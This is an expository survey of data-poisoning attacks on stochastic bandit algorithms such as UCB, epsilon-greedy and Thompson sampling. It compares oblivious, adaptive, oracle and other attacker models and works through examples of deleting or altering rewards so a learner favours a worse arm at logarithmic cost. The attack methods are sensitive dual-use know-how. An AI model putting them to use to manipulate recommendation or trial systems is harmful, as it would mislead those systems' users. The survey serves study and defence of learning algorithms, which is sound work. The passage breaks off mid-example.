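# Data poisoning of bandit algorithms by oblivious, adaptive and oracle attackers

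## What is a bandit algorithm, and how can its data be poisoned?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs are unknown at the start. A bandit algorithm is a rule for making these choices while learning from their results. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines has to keep deciding which one to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject back to William Thompson, who studied it in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient before anyone knows which treatment works best. Web companies use bandit algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and search results.

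Poisoning a learning algorithm means altering the data it learns from. A bandit algorithm learns from the rewards of the options it has tried, so an attacker who can change those rewards can steer its later choices without modifying its code.

### Arms, rewards and regret

In the stochastic version of the problem, the algorithm (the learner) chooses among K options, called arms. Arm i has a fixed mean reward μᵢ that the learner does not know. In each round t the learner chooses, or "pulls", one arm and receives that arm's mean plus random noise. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The attack papers assume that the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations from the mean are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Rewards that always lie between 0 and 1 satisfy this with σ = 0.5.

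Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, explain the setting with a news site. Each visitor sees one article, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Suppose the site has three articles, and that A would draw a click from 60% of visitors, B from 50% and C from 20%. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic easy. Keeping them fixed also ignores that readers tire of a story.) The site would get the most clicks by showing everyone A, but it has to find out that A is the best, and showing visitors B or C to find this out may lose clicks.

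Regret measures that loss. It is the expected reward given up by not always pulling the best arm. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of arm i, and Nᵢ(T) for the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds. Then

regret(T) = the sum over all arms of Δᵢ × E[Nᵢ(T)].

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret, to separate it from a stricter version that compares the learner with whichever arm did best on the actual draws. On the news site, showing B 1,000 times and C 100 times loses 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 140 expected clicks. Under this formula, regret depends on how often the learner pulls each wrong arm, and the cost of an attack depends on the same counts. A good learner must have sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

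### Three learners

Suppose that after 24 visitors the site has shown A ten times for six clicks, B ten times for five clicks, and C four times for one click. The empirical means (the averages so far) are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. The site must now choose which one to show visitor 25.

**ε-greedy** first pulls each arm once. Then, in round t, it picks an arm uniformly at random with probability εₜ, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest empirical mean. Usually εₜ decreases over time as εₜ = cK/t for some constant c. With c = 1, the exploration probability in round 25 is 3/25 = 0.12, split evenly over the three articles. The site therefore shows A with probability 0.92, and B and C with probability 0.04 each.

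**UCB**, for "upper confidence bound", gives each arm an index and pulls the arm whose index is highest. The attack literature mostly uses the version in Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, where the index of arm i is

(empirical mean of arm i) + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ),

with Nᵢ the number of pulls so far and log the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner gathers data on the arm and creeps up as rounds pass without any. The factor 3 comes from setting a parameter α to 4.5 in the general UCB rule of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. With σ = 0.5, and an assumed click or no click after each display, four rounds on the news site go like this:

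| Round | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Shown | Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.451 | 1.351 | 1.596 | C | no |
| 26 | 1.456 | 1.356 | 1.411 | A | yes |
| 27 | 1.457 | 1.361 | 1.418 | A | no |
| 28 | 1.374 | 1.366 | 1.425 | C | |

UCB first shows article C, which looks worst, because four displays are too few to rule it out. C misses another click, and its index falls below A's. Two rounds later, UCB shows C again because A has missed a click and C's bonus has slowly grown.

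**Thompson sampling** keeps a posterior for each arm, which is the distribution of plausible values for the arm's mean given the rewards so far. Each round, it draws one random value from each posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For Gaussian rewards with known σ, *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* (Korda, Kaufmann and Munos, 2013) gives the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the empirical mean with variance σ²/Nᵢ. (Liu and Shroff print the centre divided by σ², which agrees with this only when σ = 1.) Clicks are not Gaussian, but if we treat them as Gaussian with σ = 0.5, the posteriors for A, B and C in round 25 have means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 and standard deviations 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25. B's draw beats A's about 33% of the time and C's beats A's about 12% of the time, so Thompson sampling explores the close competitor more than the distant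 one without an exploration schedule. If the draws are 0.52, 0.61 and 0.40, the site shows B. If nobody clicks, B's mean falls to 5/11 = 0.45 and its standard deviation to 0.15 for the next round.

UCB does not randomize its choices, so anyone who has the same data can compute its next choice. For the other two learners, the data determine only the probability of each choice.

### Why a good learner pulls inferior arms about log T times

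Once UCB has shown A many times on the news site, A's index stays close to 0.6. UCB then shows C only when C's index, 0.2 + 1.5√(log t / N), climbs to 0.6, so N, the number of times it has shown C, stays near 14 log t. C therefore gets roughly 130 of the first 10,000 displays and 194 of the first million. The total number of visitors has to grow by about 7% before each further display of C.

That sketch ignores bad luck. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound that allows for it. If UCB pulls an inferior arm i in round t, at least one of three things must be true:

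- the best arm's index has fallen below its true mean;
- arm i's empirical mean exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus;
- the learner has pulled arm i fewer than 36σ² log T / Δᵢ² times, so the bonus is still larger than half the gap.

With the factor 3 in the bonus, each of the first two has probability at most 1/t^3.5 in round t, and those probabilities add up to a small constant however long the process runs, so only the third can account for many pulls. The expected number of pulls is at most 36σ² log T / Δᵢ² + 1.8, which for article C is about 520 in 10,000 rounds and 780 in a million. This bound is about four times the estimate from the sketch. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the same formula for σ = 1 and adds that UCB works only if σ is known.

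The other learners also reach logarithmic counts, but in different ways. Under ε-greedy, the count comes from random exploration. With εₜ = cK/t, each arm gets about c(1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or roughly c log T, random pulls. A constant ε would waste a fixed share of all rounds. The guarantee requires a large enough c. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a proof for c = 1/d², where d must be smaller than the smallest gap. The smallest gap on the news site is 0.1, so c has to exceed 100, and the site would show articles entirely at random to its first 300 visitors. The simulations in the two founding attack papers, by Jun and colleagues and by Liu and Shroff, use εₜ = 1/t without regard to this condition.

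Korda and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret with the best possible constant when each reward distribution has one unknown parameter. For Gaussian rewards with known variance, this means about 2σ² log T / Δᵢ² pulls of arm i. If the variance is also unknown, optimality depends on the prior (the distribution assumed before any data), and *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) proves the optimal rate for a class of conservative priors.

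Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner cannot do well on every problem if it pulls inferior arms only a handful of times and then stops. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Any learner that does reasonably well on every such problem must, in the long run, pull arm i at least log T / kl(μᵢ, μ) times, where μ is the best arm's mean and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. The proof considers a second news site, identical except that C is a little better than A. A learner that gave up on C after a few displays would often be unable to tell which site it was on, and on the second site it would keep losing clicks forever. With a million visitors, the theorem requires about 41 displays of C and about 680 of B, which is much harder to tell from A.

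So the number of pulls of a suboptimal arm has logarithmic upper and lower bounds. Most attack proofs need only the upper bound, in a form that Jun and colleagues derive for any learner. Each pull of arm i adds Δᵢ to the regret, so if total regret is at most C log T for some constant C, the learner pulls arm i at most (C/Δᵢ) log T times on average.

### The poisoning protocol

Now put an attacker between the site's visitors and the learner. Jun and colleagues describe each round in four steps:

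1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The world produces the true reward r⁰ for that arm.
3. The attacker observes the arm and r⁰, and chooses a number α, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives r = r⁰ − α and updates its estimates.

A positive α makes the arm look worse than it is. (Liu and Shroff add the change instead of subtracting it, so their signs are reversed.) The learner never finds out r⁰ and does not know that an attacker exists. In this basic version, the attacker knows σ but, like the learner, does not know the mean rewards. Other papers vary what the attacker sees and knows, and when he must commit to an attack.

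The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm, which is an inferior arm. Suppose the target is article C. In round 26 of the table above, UCB showed A and the visitor clicked. If the attacker deletes that click, then r⁰ = 1, α = 1 and the learner records 0. A's empirical mean becomes 6/11 instead of 7/11, and its index in round 27 is 1.367 instead of 1.457. C's index is 1.418, so the site shows visitor 27 article C instead of A.

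That deletion cost the attacker 1. The attack cost over T rounds is the total size of all the changes, |α₁| + |α₂| + … + |α_T|. Liu and Shroff also allow other ways of combining the changes, and use the square root of the summed squares when the attacker edits a stored batch of data. Cost is a crude proxy for the chance of detection or for effort. In a log of zeros and ones, changing one reward from 0 to −50 costs as much as deleting fifty clicks, but would be much easier to spot. The protocol puts no limit on α.

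An attack is successful if the learner pulls the target arm in all but o(T) of the T rounds and the total cost is also o(T), where o(T) is any quantity that becomes negligible next to T as T grows. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) sets the same goal. Without the condition on cost, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could make C look like the best article by adding a fixed amount to its reward each time it appears. If he adds 0.5 at every display and the attack works, the site shows C to nearly everyone, and the total cost is close to 500,000 over a million visitors.

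Jun and colleagues point out that it is far cheaper to drag the rivals down. The attacker then pays only when the learner pulls something other than C. Once C looks like the best arm in the altered data, a learner with logarithmic regret treats A and B as the inferior arms, and pulls them only about log T times. If each change has a bounded size, the total cost is about log T as well. This is where the pull counts of the previous part come in: the bill is the number of non-target pulls multiplied by the average change per pull. It also means that the quality which makes a learner good, that it soon stops wasting rounds on arms that look bad, keeps the attacker's bill low. (The attack papers use the word gap, and the same symbol Δᵢ, for the difference that matters to the attacker, which is the rival's mean minus the target's, or zero if that is negative. On the news site with target C, these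 gaps are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B.)

The site's regret, measured in true rewards, grows linearly with T. Because the site shows C almost all the time, it loses about 0.4 clicks per visitor, or about 400,000 per million visitors. Judged by the altered rewards, it would seem to be doing well. Poisoning therefore differs from the adversarial bandit problem, in which an opponent sets the rewards but the learner earns whatever it observes.

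An attack's success depends on what happens as T grows, so a single run can't establish it, but simulations by Jun and colleagues give some idea of the scale. They used two arms with Gaussian noise. In one run against ε-greedy, with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the inferior target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and 6 times without it. Over ten million rounds, UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds under attack and 156 times without it.

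### Where an attacker could get at the rewards

Jun and colleagues motivate their protocol by the way large companies run these systems, with separate components for choosing arms, collecting rewards and updating the policy. A click arrives some time after the site shows an article, so one component has to join it to the record of which article it was for. Another sends the joined records to the component that updates the learner. An attacker who controls either the joining or the sending component could delete a click, and would know the arm and the true reward for the current round and all earlier ones, as the protocol requires. Such an attacker is probably an insider, or someone who has already broken into the company's systems.

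An attacker doesn't have to act in real time when the learner updates in batches. In Liu and Shroff's example, a news site collects clicks all day and updates the learner at night. Until then, the day's records sit in a buffer, and an attacker with access to it can look over the whole batch before deciding what to change. His aim is also narrower, as he only wants the learner to pull the target arm with high probability in the next round after the update.

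Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, doubt that anyone could rewrite genuine feedback round after round. They argue that an attacker on a restaurant recommendation platform cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can register fake accounts and post invented reviews. In advertising, an attacker can generate fake clicks. The objection seems fair for outsiders, but it does not address insiders. Attackers who rely on fake users also face a different problem, because they can add records but not remove them.

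Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a news site show readers of one political camp only the articles that reinforce or convert their opinions, or keep an important article away from certain readers. In a clinical trial, they suggest, an attacker might funnel most patients towards one treatment or lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about whether it beats the control. They present these as possibilities rather than past incidents. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations with two artificial arms. Liu and Shroff also rely on proofs and artificial arms, and Zuo on proofs alone. Zeng and colleagues come somewhat closer to practice by taking the click probabilities in their simulation from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but they still attack a learner that they run themselves.

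## How do attacker models differ, and what do "oblivious", "adaptive" and "oracle" mean?

In the protocol of Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and what reward the arm produced, but does not know the true mean rewards. Other papers study attackers who see less, know more or change something other than rewards, and describe them with terms such as "oblivious", "adaptive" and "oracle". "Oblivious" and "adaptive" describe what an attacker reacts to while the learner runs, and "oracle" describes what the attacker knows about the arms before the learner starts. The three terms therefore do not form a single scale from weakest to strongest.

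An attack can be both oracle and oblivious. Suppose the click rates on the news site are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for the target, C. An attacker who knows these rates could decide, before the first visitor arrives, to subtract 0.45 from every reward for A and 0.35 from every reward for B, and to leave C's rewards unchanged. A and B then each appear to have a mean reward of 0.15. This is the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues with a margin of 0.05, and setting the amounts requires the true means. The attack is also oblivious because the rule is the same in every round whatever the learner does.

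Describing an attacker properly takes about seven questions:

- What does he see before he acts: nothing, the earlier rounds, or the current arm and its reward too?
- Does he know the true mean rewards?
- What does he know about the learner? He might know nothing, know which algorithm it runs, or be able to reproduce its internal state.
- What can he change?
- When can he act?
- How does his cost add up, and does it have a cap?
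- What does he want the learner to do?

### The older meaning of "oblivious" and "adaptive"

The terms "oblivious" and "adaptive" come from the adversarial bandit problem, where an opponent sets the rewards that the learner earns. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the opponent oblivious if the rewards it sets do not depend on the learner's actions, and non-oblivious if it may adapt to the learner's past behaviour. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) uses "non-oblivious" and "adaptive" as synonyms. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) distinguishes the two kinds of opponent by memory, where an oblivious opponent remembers no rounds of play and an adaptive one remembers all of them.

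An adaptive opponent makes regret hard to interpret. Regret compares the learner with the best single arm on the rewards the opponent set, but those rewards depended on what the learner did, so a learner that had pulled one arm throughout might have faced different ones. Suppose an opponent gives every article a reward of 0 forever if the site shows A to its first visitor, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. A site that shows A first has almost no regret in the usual sense, because all articles are equally worthless from then on. Yet if it had shown B first, every visitor would have clicked.

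In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by pulling one arm throughout, with the opponent reacting to those pulls. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unbounded memory. If the opponent's memory is bounded, they can convert any algorithm with sublinear regret into one with sublinear policy regret.

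This difficulty does not arise when an attacker poisons a stochastic bandit, because he changes the recorded rewards, not the actual ones. If the news site had shown A to everyone, it would have received 0.6 clicks per visitor whatever he did to the log. Regret measured in true rewards therefore keeps its ordinary meaning, even against an attacker who reacts to everything.

In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) give two reasons why, in the setting they study, a learner cannot simply treat the altered rewards as an adversarial bandit and run an algorithm built for that problem. The attacker's change can depend on the arm the learner has just pulled, whereas the opponent in an adversarial bandit sets the rewards before the pull. They also measure regret in the clean rewards, not the altered ones. Their setting is the linear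 bandit, where a vector of features describes each arm and the mean reward is a linear function of those features. One adversary sets the true rewards in reaction to past rounds, and another sees which arm the learner pulled and then corrupts the reward the learner observes. They report that Yang and colleagues (2020) paired an oblivious setter of rewards with a corrupter who sees the arm, so neither "oblivious" nor "adaptive" fully describes the adversary in that paper.

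The two problems are harder to tell apart in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). Rewards there start out stochastic and an attacker then alters some of them, but the altered reward counts as what the learner earns. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) count true rewards in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, but think either choice can be reasonable, depending for example on whether a fake ad click is worth anything to the platform. They add that the two regrets differ by at most a constant times the corruption budget C. The choice therefore matters little when C is small, as long as C covers the changes to all the arms being compared.

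### Three things that "adaptive" can mean

Lykouris and colleagues call their attacker adaptive because he reacts to history. Each round in their model goes as follows:

1. The learner fixes a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm, including those the learner will not pull.
3. The attacker looks at all these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and alters the rewards as he likes between 0 and 1.
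4. The learner draws an arm and observes its altered reward.

The attacker must choose the corruption before knowing which arm the learner will draw. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) uses the same order and also calls the adversary adaptive.

In round 26 on the news site, UCB showed A and the visitor clicked. The history-adaptive attacker would know whether this visitor would have clicked on each of the three articles but, if the learner randomizes, not which one the site was about to show. The attacker of Jun and colleagues sees that the site showed A and the visitor clicked, but learns nothing about B or C in that round. Seeing the arm is still far more useful than knowing how the visitor would respond to every article, because the attacker can limit his changes to the rounds where they have an effect.

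Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, call an attacker "fully adaptive" if he can adjust after seeing the learner's decision in the current round. Liu and Shroff make the same distinction between their own attacker, who responds to the learner's decision, and the one in Lykouris and colleagues, who has to attack all the arms before the learner chooses.

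Liu and Shroff, however, call their online attack an "adaptive attack strategy" mainly because the attacker knows neither the true means nor which algorithm the learner runs, and so has to work out from the rewards how far to lower each rival. Jun and colleagues use the word in a similar way when they ask for an attack cost that is "adaptive to the problem difficulty". Their example of an attack without this property takes the same fixed amount off every rival. On the news site, taking off 0.5 would work, but it would be 0.1 more than necessary on each display of A and 0.2 more on each display of B. Taking off 0.35 would fail, because it would leave A at 0.25, still above C. An attack that is adaptive in this sense adjusts to the arms, and it can do so whether or not it reacts to the learner's latest move.

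How much an attacker gains from seeing the current arm, rather than only the history, also depends on the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that in the adversarial problem, oblivious and non-oblivious opponents differ only if the learner randomizes, since an opponent facing a deterministic learner can simulate it from start to finish and fix a bad sequence of rewards in advance. A poisoning attacker cannot fully simulate the run because it does not know in advance who will click. It can still predict UCB's next choice from the log, so knowing the algorithm can make up for not seeing the arm. Lykouris and colleagues explain that deterministic algorithms for stochastic bandits are so fragile because this predictability lets the attacker corrupt the best arm exactly when the learner is about to select it.

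### "Weak" and "strong" adversaries, and what each pays

Many papers on defence use the words "weak" and "strong" instead. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) defines a weak adversary as one who chooses the corruption before seeing the learner's action, and a strong adversary as one who chooses it afterwards. Di and Gu use the terms the same way. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) proves a separate lower bound on regret for each type of adversary, in a setting where the arms lie on a continuum and similar arms have similar rewards.

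Unfortunately, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use a scale with three steps, on which "weak" means oblivious and the adversary whom Liu and colleagues call weak becomes "medium". They also mention a pair of older names, "adaptive-online" for medium and "adaptive-offline" for strong. The names line up like this:

| What the attacker can react to | Names in use |
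|---|---|
| Nothing the learner does | "oblivious"; "weak" in Wang and colleagues |
| Earlier rounds but not the current arm | "adaptive" in Lykouris and colleagues; "weak" in Liu and colleagues and in Di and Gu; "medium" or "adaptive-online" in Wang and colleagues |
| The current arm as well | "fully adaptive" in Ding and colleagues; "strong" in Liu and colleagues, Di and Gu and Wang and colleagues; also "adaptive-offline" in the last |

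An attacker who sees the current arm before acting can achieve the same effect with much smaller total changes to the rewards. Suppose the site shows A to a random 1% of a million visitors, and the attacker wants A to look 0.45 worse than it is. If he can wait until A appears, he makes about 10,000 changes of 0.45, for a total of 4,500. If he has to commit before each draw, he must lower A's reward in all million rounds, for a total of 450,000, even though A isn't shown in most of them. The ratio is 100, or one divided by the probability of showing A. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who corrupts the best arm's reward whenever the learner pulls it may need total changes of only a multiple of log T, while one who commits in advance has to make changes in all T rounds for the same effect.

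Liu and colleagues show that one can also describe the difference between strong and weak adversaries by how their corruption is measured, instead of by what they observe. Both can list in advance the change they would make to each arm if the learner pulled it. The strong adversary loses nothing by doing this, because after the draw he simply makes the change listed for the arm that came up. His corruption is measured by that one change, while the weak adversary's is measured by the largest change on the list, whichever arm the learner pulls.

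On this reading, a description of what an attacker sees is incomplete unless it also says which changes count toward the attack's cost. Consider the fixed rule for A and B described earlier, used against a learner with logarithmic regret. If only changes to the articles the site shows count, the cost is a multiple of log T. If the largest planned change in every round counts, the cost is 0.45 × T. A successful attack's cost must become negligible next to T, so the same attack succeeds under the first definition of cost and fails under the second.

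Liu and colleagues list five measures of an attack's size from work on linear bandits. The smallest is the sum of changes to pulled arms, and the largest is T times the biggest change to any arm in any round. One in between is the square root of the product of T and the summed squares of the changes to pulled arms. It gives 45,000 for the attack on A just described, ten times the plain sum. One regret bound may therefore look worse than another only because its measure gives a smaller C.

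The papers also differ in whether C is a cap. For Lykouris and colleagues, an instance is C-corrupted only if the total corruption stays below C in every possible run. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, C is a random quantity equal to the total corruption in a given run. Jun and colleagues, like Liu and Shroff, set no cap and assume that the attacker tries to keep the total corruption low.

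### Oblivious, prescient and malicious adversaries

In another line of work, the attacker has no budget, and how often he can act is random. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) illustrates the problem with a survey of academics to find which of several departments has the highest median salary. Some answers are wrong because people hide their income, convert currencies incorrectly or give a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. In the model, each pull returns a genuine sample with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a sample from an arbitrary contaminating distribution. The learner's goal is to identify the arm with the highest true median in as few pulls as possible, not to keep regret low.

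The paper defines three adversaries:

- The oblivious adversary chooses all the contaminating distributions in advance, and which samples they hit has nothing to do with the true values.
- The prescient adversary may choose the contaminated values with knowledge of every true reward, past and future, and of when contamination will strike. He cannot influence when it does.
- The malicious adversary may also make contamination more likely for some true values than for others, as long as its overall probability stays at ε.

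The learner needs the same order of samples against the prescient adversary as against the oblivious one. An example shows why foresight helps so little. Suppose the adversary controls a tenth of the answers (ε = 0.1) and wants to make a department look badly paid. His best option is to replace those answers with absurdly low numbers. The median of all answers then falls where 0.1 + 0.9F = 0.5, with F the share of true salaries below that point, so F = 0.444 and the observed median is the 44th percentile of the true salaries instead of the 50th. Knowing everyone's true salary does not change this calculation. The malicious adversary does better, because he can arrange for all the spoiled answers to come from people who earn more than the median. The condition becomes 0.1 + F = 0.5, and the median falls to the 40th percentile. This fits the paper's remark that the malicious case is worse by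 at most a factor of about two.

The paper uses medians because a small share of corrupted rewards can shift a mean a long way. If salaries in a survey range from zero to a million dollars, corrupting a tenth of the answers could move the mean by about 100,000 dollars. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) keeps the oblivious adversary but compares means, and it has to assume that the contamination leaves the true best arm identifiable.

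"Oblivious" has two meanings in this work. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use it for an adversary whose choices don't depend on the learner's actions, and Altschuler and colleagues use it for one whose choices don't depend on the true rewards. The prescient adversary knows the future, but it would still count as oblivious in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's older sense, because its definition refers only to the data and not to the learner's choices.

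Lykouris and colleagues think that assumptions like obliviousness are too benign, because a saboteur would put the faulty data at the beginning, where a small amount can reverse the order of two arms. Altschuler and colleagues defend the oblivious model as a description of measurement errors, careless survey answers and software tests distorted by bugs. Both seem right about their own cases, since random contamination is a poor model of sabotage but much bad data has other causes.

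### What an oracle knows, and what it doesn't

Jun and colleagues use "oracle attack" for one that an attacker could compute if he knew the true means of the arms, and they describe it as impractical because he almost never does. The attack works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm, provided the learner's regret is sublinear. Ding and colleagues use "omniscient" for an attacker who may know the learner's algorithm, the true parameters, the random noise and the arm just pulled. Liu and Shroff define regret by comparison with "an oracle that always pulls the optimal arm", but this oracle is an imaginary player, not an attacker.

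Bogunovic and colleagues give the attacker what they call complete knowledge of the problem. He knows the arms and the parameter vector that determines their mean rewards, and he sees both the chosen arm and the noise before deciding on a change. In this report's terms, he is action-aware and also knows what an oracle attacker knows. Their description does not mention the learner's algorithm, but this matters less than it seems because of the paper's purpose.

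An attack is more alarming when the attacker needs less knowledge or power, which is why Jun and colleagues stress that theirs works without knowing the arms' mean rewards. A guarantee for the learner, however, is more reassuring when it holds against stronger attackers. If a paper proves that a learner's regret stays low against every attacker within set limits on what they observe and how much they corrupt the data, the proof also covers attackers who know the mean rewards or the algorithm, whether or not the paper mentions this.

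Knowledge of the learner also comes in degrees:

- The oracle attack and Liu and Shroff's online attack rely only on the learner having low regret.
- The attack of Jun and colleagues on ε-greedy uses the fact that the learner exploits the highest empirical mean, but not its schedule for exploring.
- Liu and Shroff tailor their attack on a stored batch to the algorithm that will learn from it.
- *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) has an attacker who knows the learner's policy and its current probability for every arm, but not the random numbers it will use to draw one.

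It isn't obvious whether knowing the arms' means or knowing the learner's algorithm helps an attacker more. Jun and colleagues find that an attacker who knows that the learner runs UCB and knows the number of rounds T, but not the means, can succeed while changing the rewards less in total than the oracle attack does when T is large. This attacker can also improve his estimates of the means as he sees more true rewards, but watching a randomizing learner for longer does not tell him which arm it will draw next.

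### What attackers change, when they act and what they want

Most of these attackers alter the reward of the arm the learner has pulled. In the policy-gradient paper, the attacker shifts the arms' expected rewards instead of the realized feedback, which the paper suggests could make him more powerful than the usual attacker for the same C. Ding and colleagues also consider attacks on context. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a list of features for each arm before it chooses, such as how well an article matches the visitor's interests. The attacker falsifies these features but leaves the reward unchanged, and the attack is measured by the total distance he moves the features of all the arms. He has to act before the learner pulls an arm, which changes the order of moves.

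Some attackers can act only once. Liu and Shroff's batch attacker edits the day's records before the nightly update. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study a learner that starts with a log of past interactions. The attacker sees the genuine log, knows the learner's policy and the length of the run, and adds fake records before deployment. Each fake reward must be a valid value, such as a rating from one to five stars, and the size of the attack is measured by the number of fake records. Both papers call their attacks "offline", but the "adaptive-offline" adversary that Wang and colleagues mention is different because it intervenes in every round.

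In the attack papers, the attacker wants the learner to pull a chosen target arm, while the defence papers usually assume an attacker who wants to maximise regret. Pulling an inferior target in nearly every round produces linear regret, so a learner whose regret stays sublinear is safe from both. A learner that resists target-arm attacks can still suffer a great deal of regret, since an attacker could make it switch between several bad arms.

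In the table, "covered" means that a guarantee for the learner holds whether or not the attacker has this knowledge.

| Attacker | Sees before acting | Knows true means? | Knows the learner's algorithm? | Changes, and how the cost counts | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, oracle attack | Current arm | Yes | No, only that its regret is low | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes | Target arm |
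| Jun and colleagues, attack on UCB | Past rounds, current arm and its reward | No | Yes | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes | Target arm |
| Liu and Shroff, online attack | Past rounds, current arm and its reward | No | No, only that its regret is low | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes | Target arm |
| Liu and Shroff, batch attack | The whole stored batch | No | Yes | Stored rewards; square root of summed squares | Target arm in the next round |
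| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | The genuine log, before deployment only | No | Yes | Adds legal records; number of records | Target arm after deployment |
| Lykouris and colleagues | Past rounds, all arms' current rewards, arm probabilities | Covered | Covered | All arms' rewards; largest change per round, summed | High regret |
| *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* | Past rounds, arm probabilities | Covered | Yes | All arms' expected rewards; largest change per round, summed | High regret |
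| Altschuler and colleagues | Oblivious: nothing. Prescient and malicious: all true rewards, past and future | Covered | Covered | A random share ε of samples, by any amount | To hide the best arm |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Current arm and its noise | Yes | Covered | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes, capped at C | High regret |
| Wang and colleagues | Current arm and its reward | Covered | Covered | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes | High regret |
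| Ding and colleagues, attack on rewards | Current arm, its noise and everything earlier | Yes | Yes | Pulled arm's reward; sum of changes, capped at C | High regret |

The attacker in Zeng and colleagues (2026) is the hardest to label. It studies the whole log before adding to it, so it is fully adaptive to the data it poisons. But it is oblivious to the choices it is trying to influence, because it can't see or change anything once the learner is running. It still knows more about the learner than the oracle attacker in Jun and colleagues does.

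## What can an attacker do without seeing the learner's current choice?

An attacker who must choose his changes before the learner picks an arm can still make UCB or Thompson sampling pull a bad arm almost all the time, and the number of rounds he has to alter grows only as log T. He makes the changes at the very start, when the learner has little data and pulls every arm about equally often, so not knowing which arm comes next hardly matters.

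This applies to both the oblivious attacker, who plans everything before the first round, and the history-adaptive attacker, who can revise the plan between rounds.

### Counting corruption when the attacker commits first

The protocol of Lykouris and colleagues covers both. The attacker sees every arm's true reward but has to fix all the altered ones before the learner draws an arm. Write rₜ(a) for the true reward of arm a in round t, and r̃ₜ(a) for the value that the attacker puts in its place. The corruption in that round is

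cₜ = the largest value of |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| over all arms a,

and the budget C caps the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T.

Suppose the next visitor to the news site would click on A or B but not on C, and the attacker deletes both clicks. The round's corruption is 1 rather than 2, because the visitor sees only one article and so at most one deletion can reach the learner. It is still 1 if the site shows C, although neither deletion then has any effect. Corruption is measured by the largest change to any one article's reward because the attacker chose his changes when the site could still have shown any of the articles.

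The maximum can overstate the damage when the attacker corrupts arms that don't matter. Lykouris and colleagues therefore also give a version that totals the corruption of each arm separately, so the regret from an inferior arm depends only on that arm's total or the best arm's, whichever is larger. The formula must include the best arm's total because the simplest attacks corrupt only that arm.

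### How 400 units of corruption can cost 400,000

Active arm elimination shows the weakness most clearly. This learner pulls its arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each empirical mean, and permanently discards an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. For example, arms A and B might have means 0.9 and 0.5 over T = 1,000,000 rounds, with intervals that extend √(2 ln T / N) on either side of the empirical mean after N pulls of each arm. Since 2 ln T is about 27.6, the learner discards the arm with the lower empirical mean once the two empirical means differ by more than 2√(27.6/N).

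Without an attacker, the difference is about 0.4. The learner discards B after roughly 691 pulls of each arm, having lost about 276 units of reward, and pulls A from then on.

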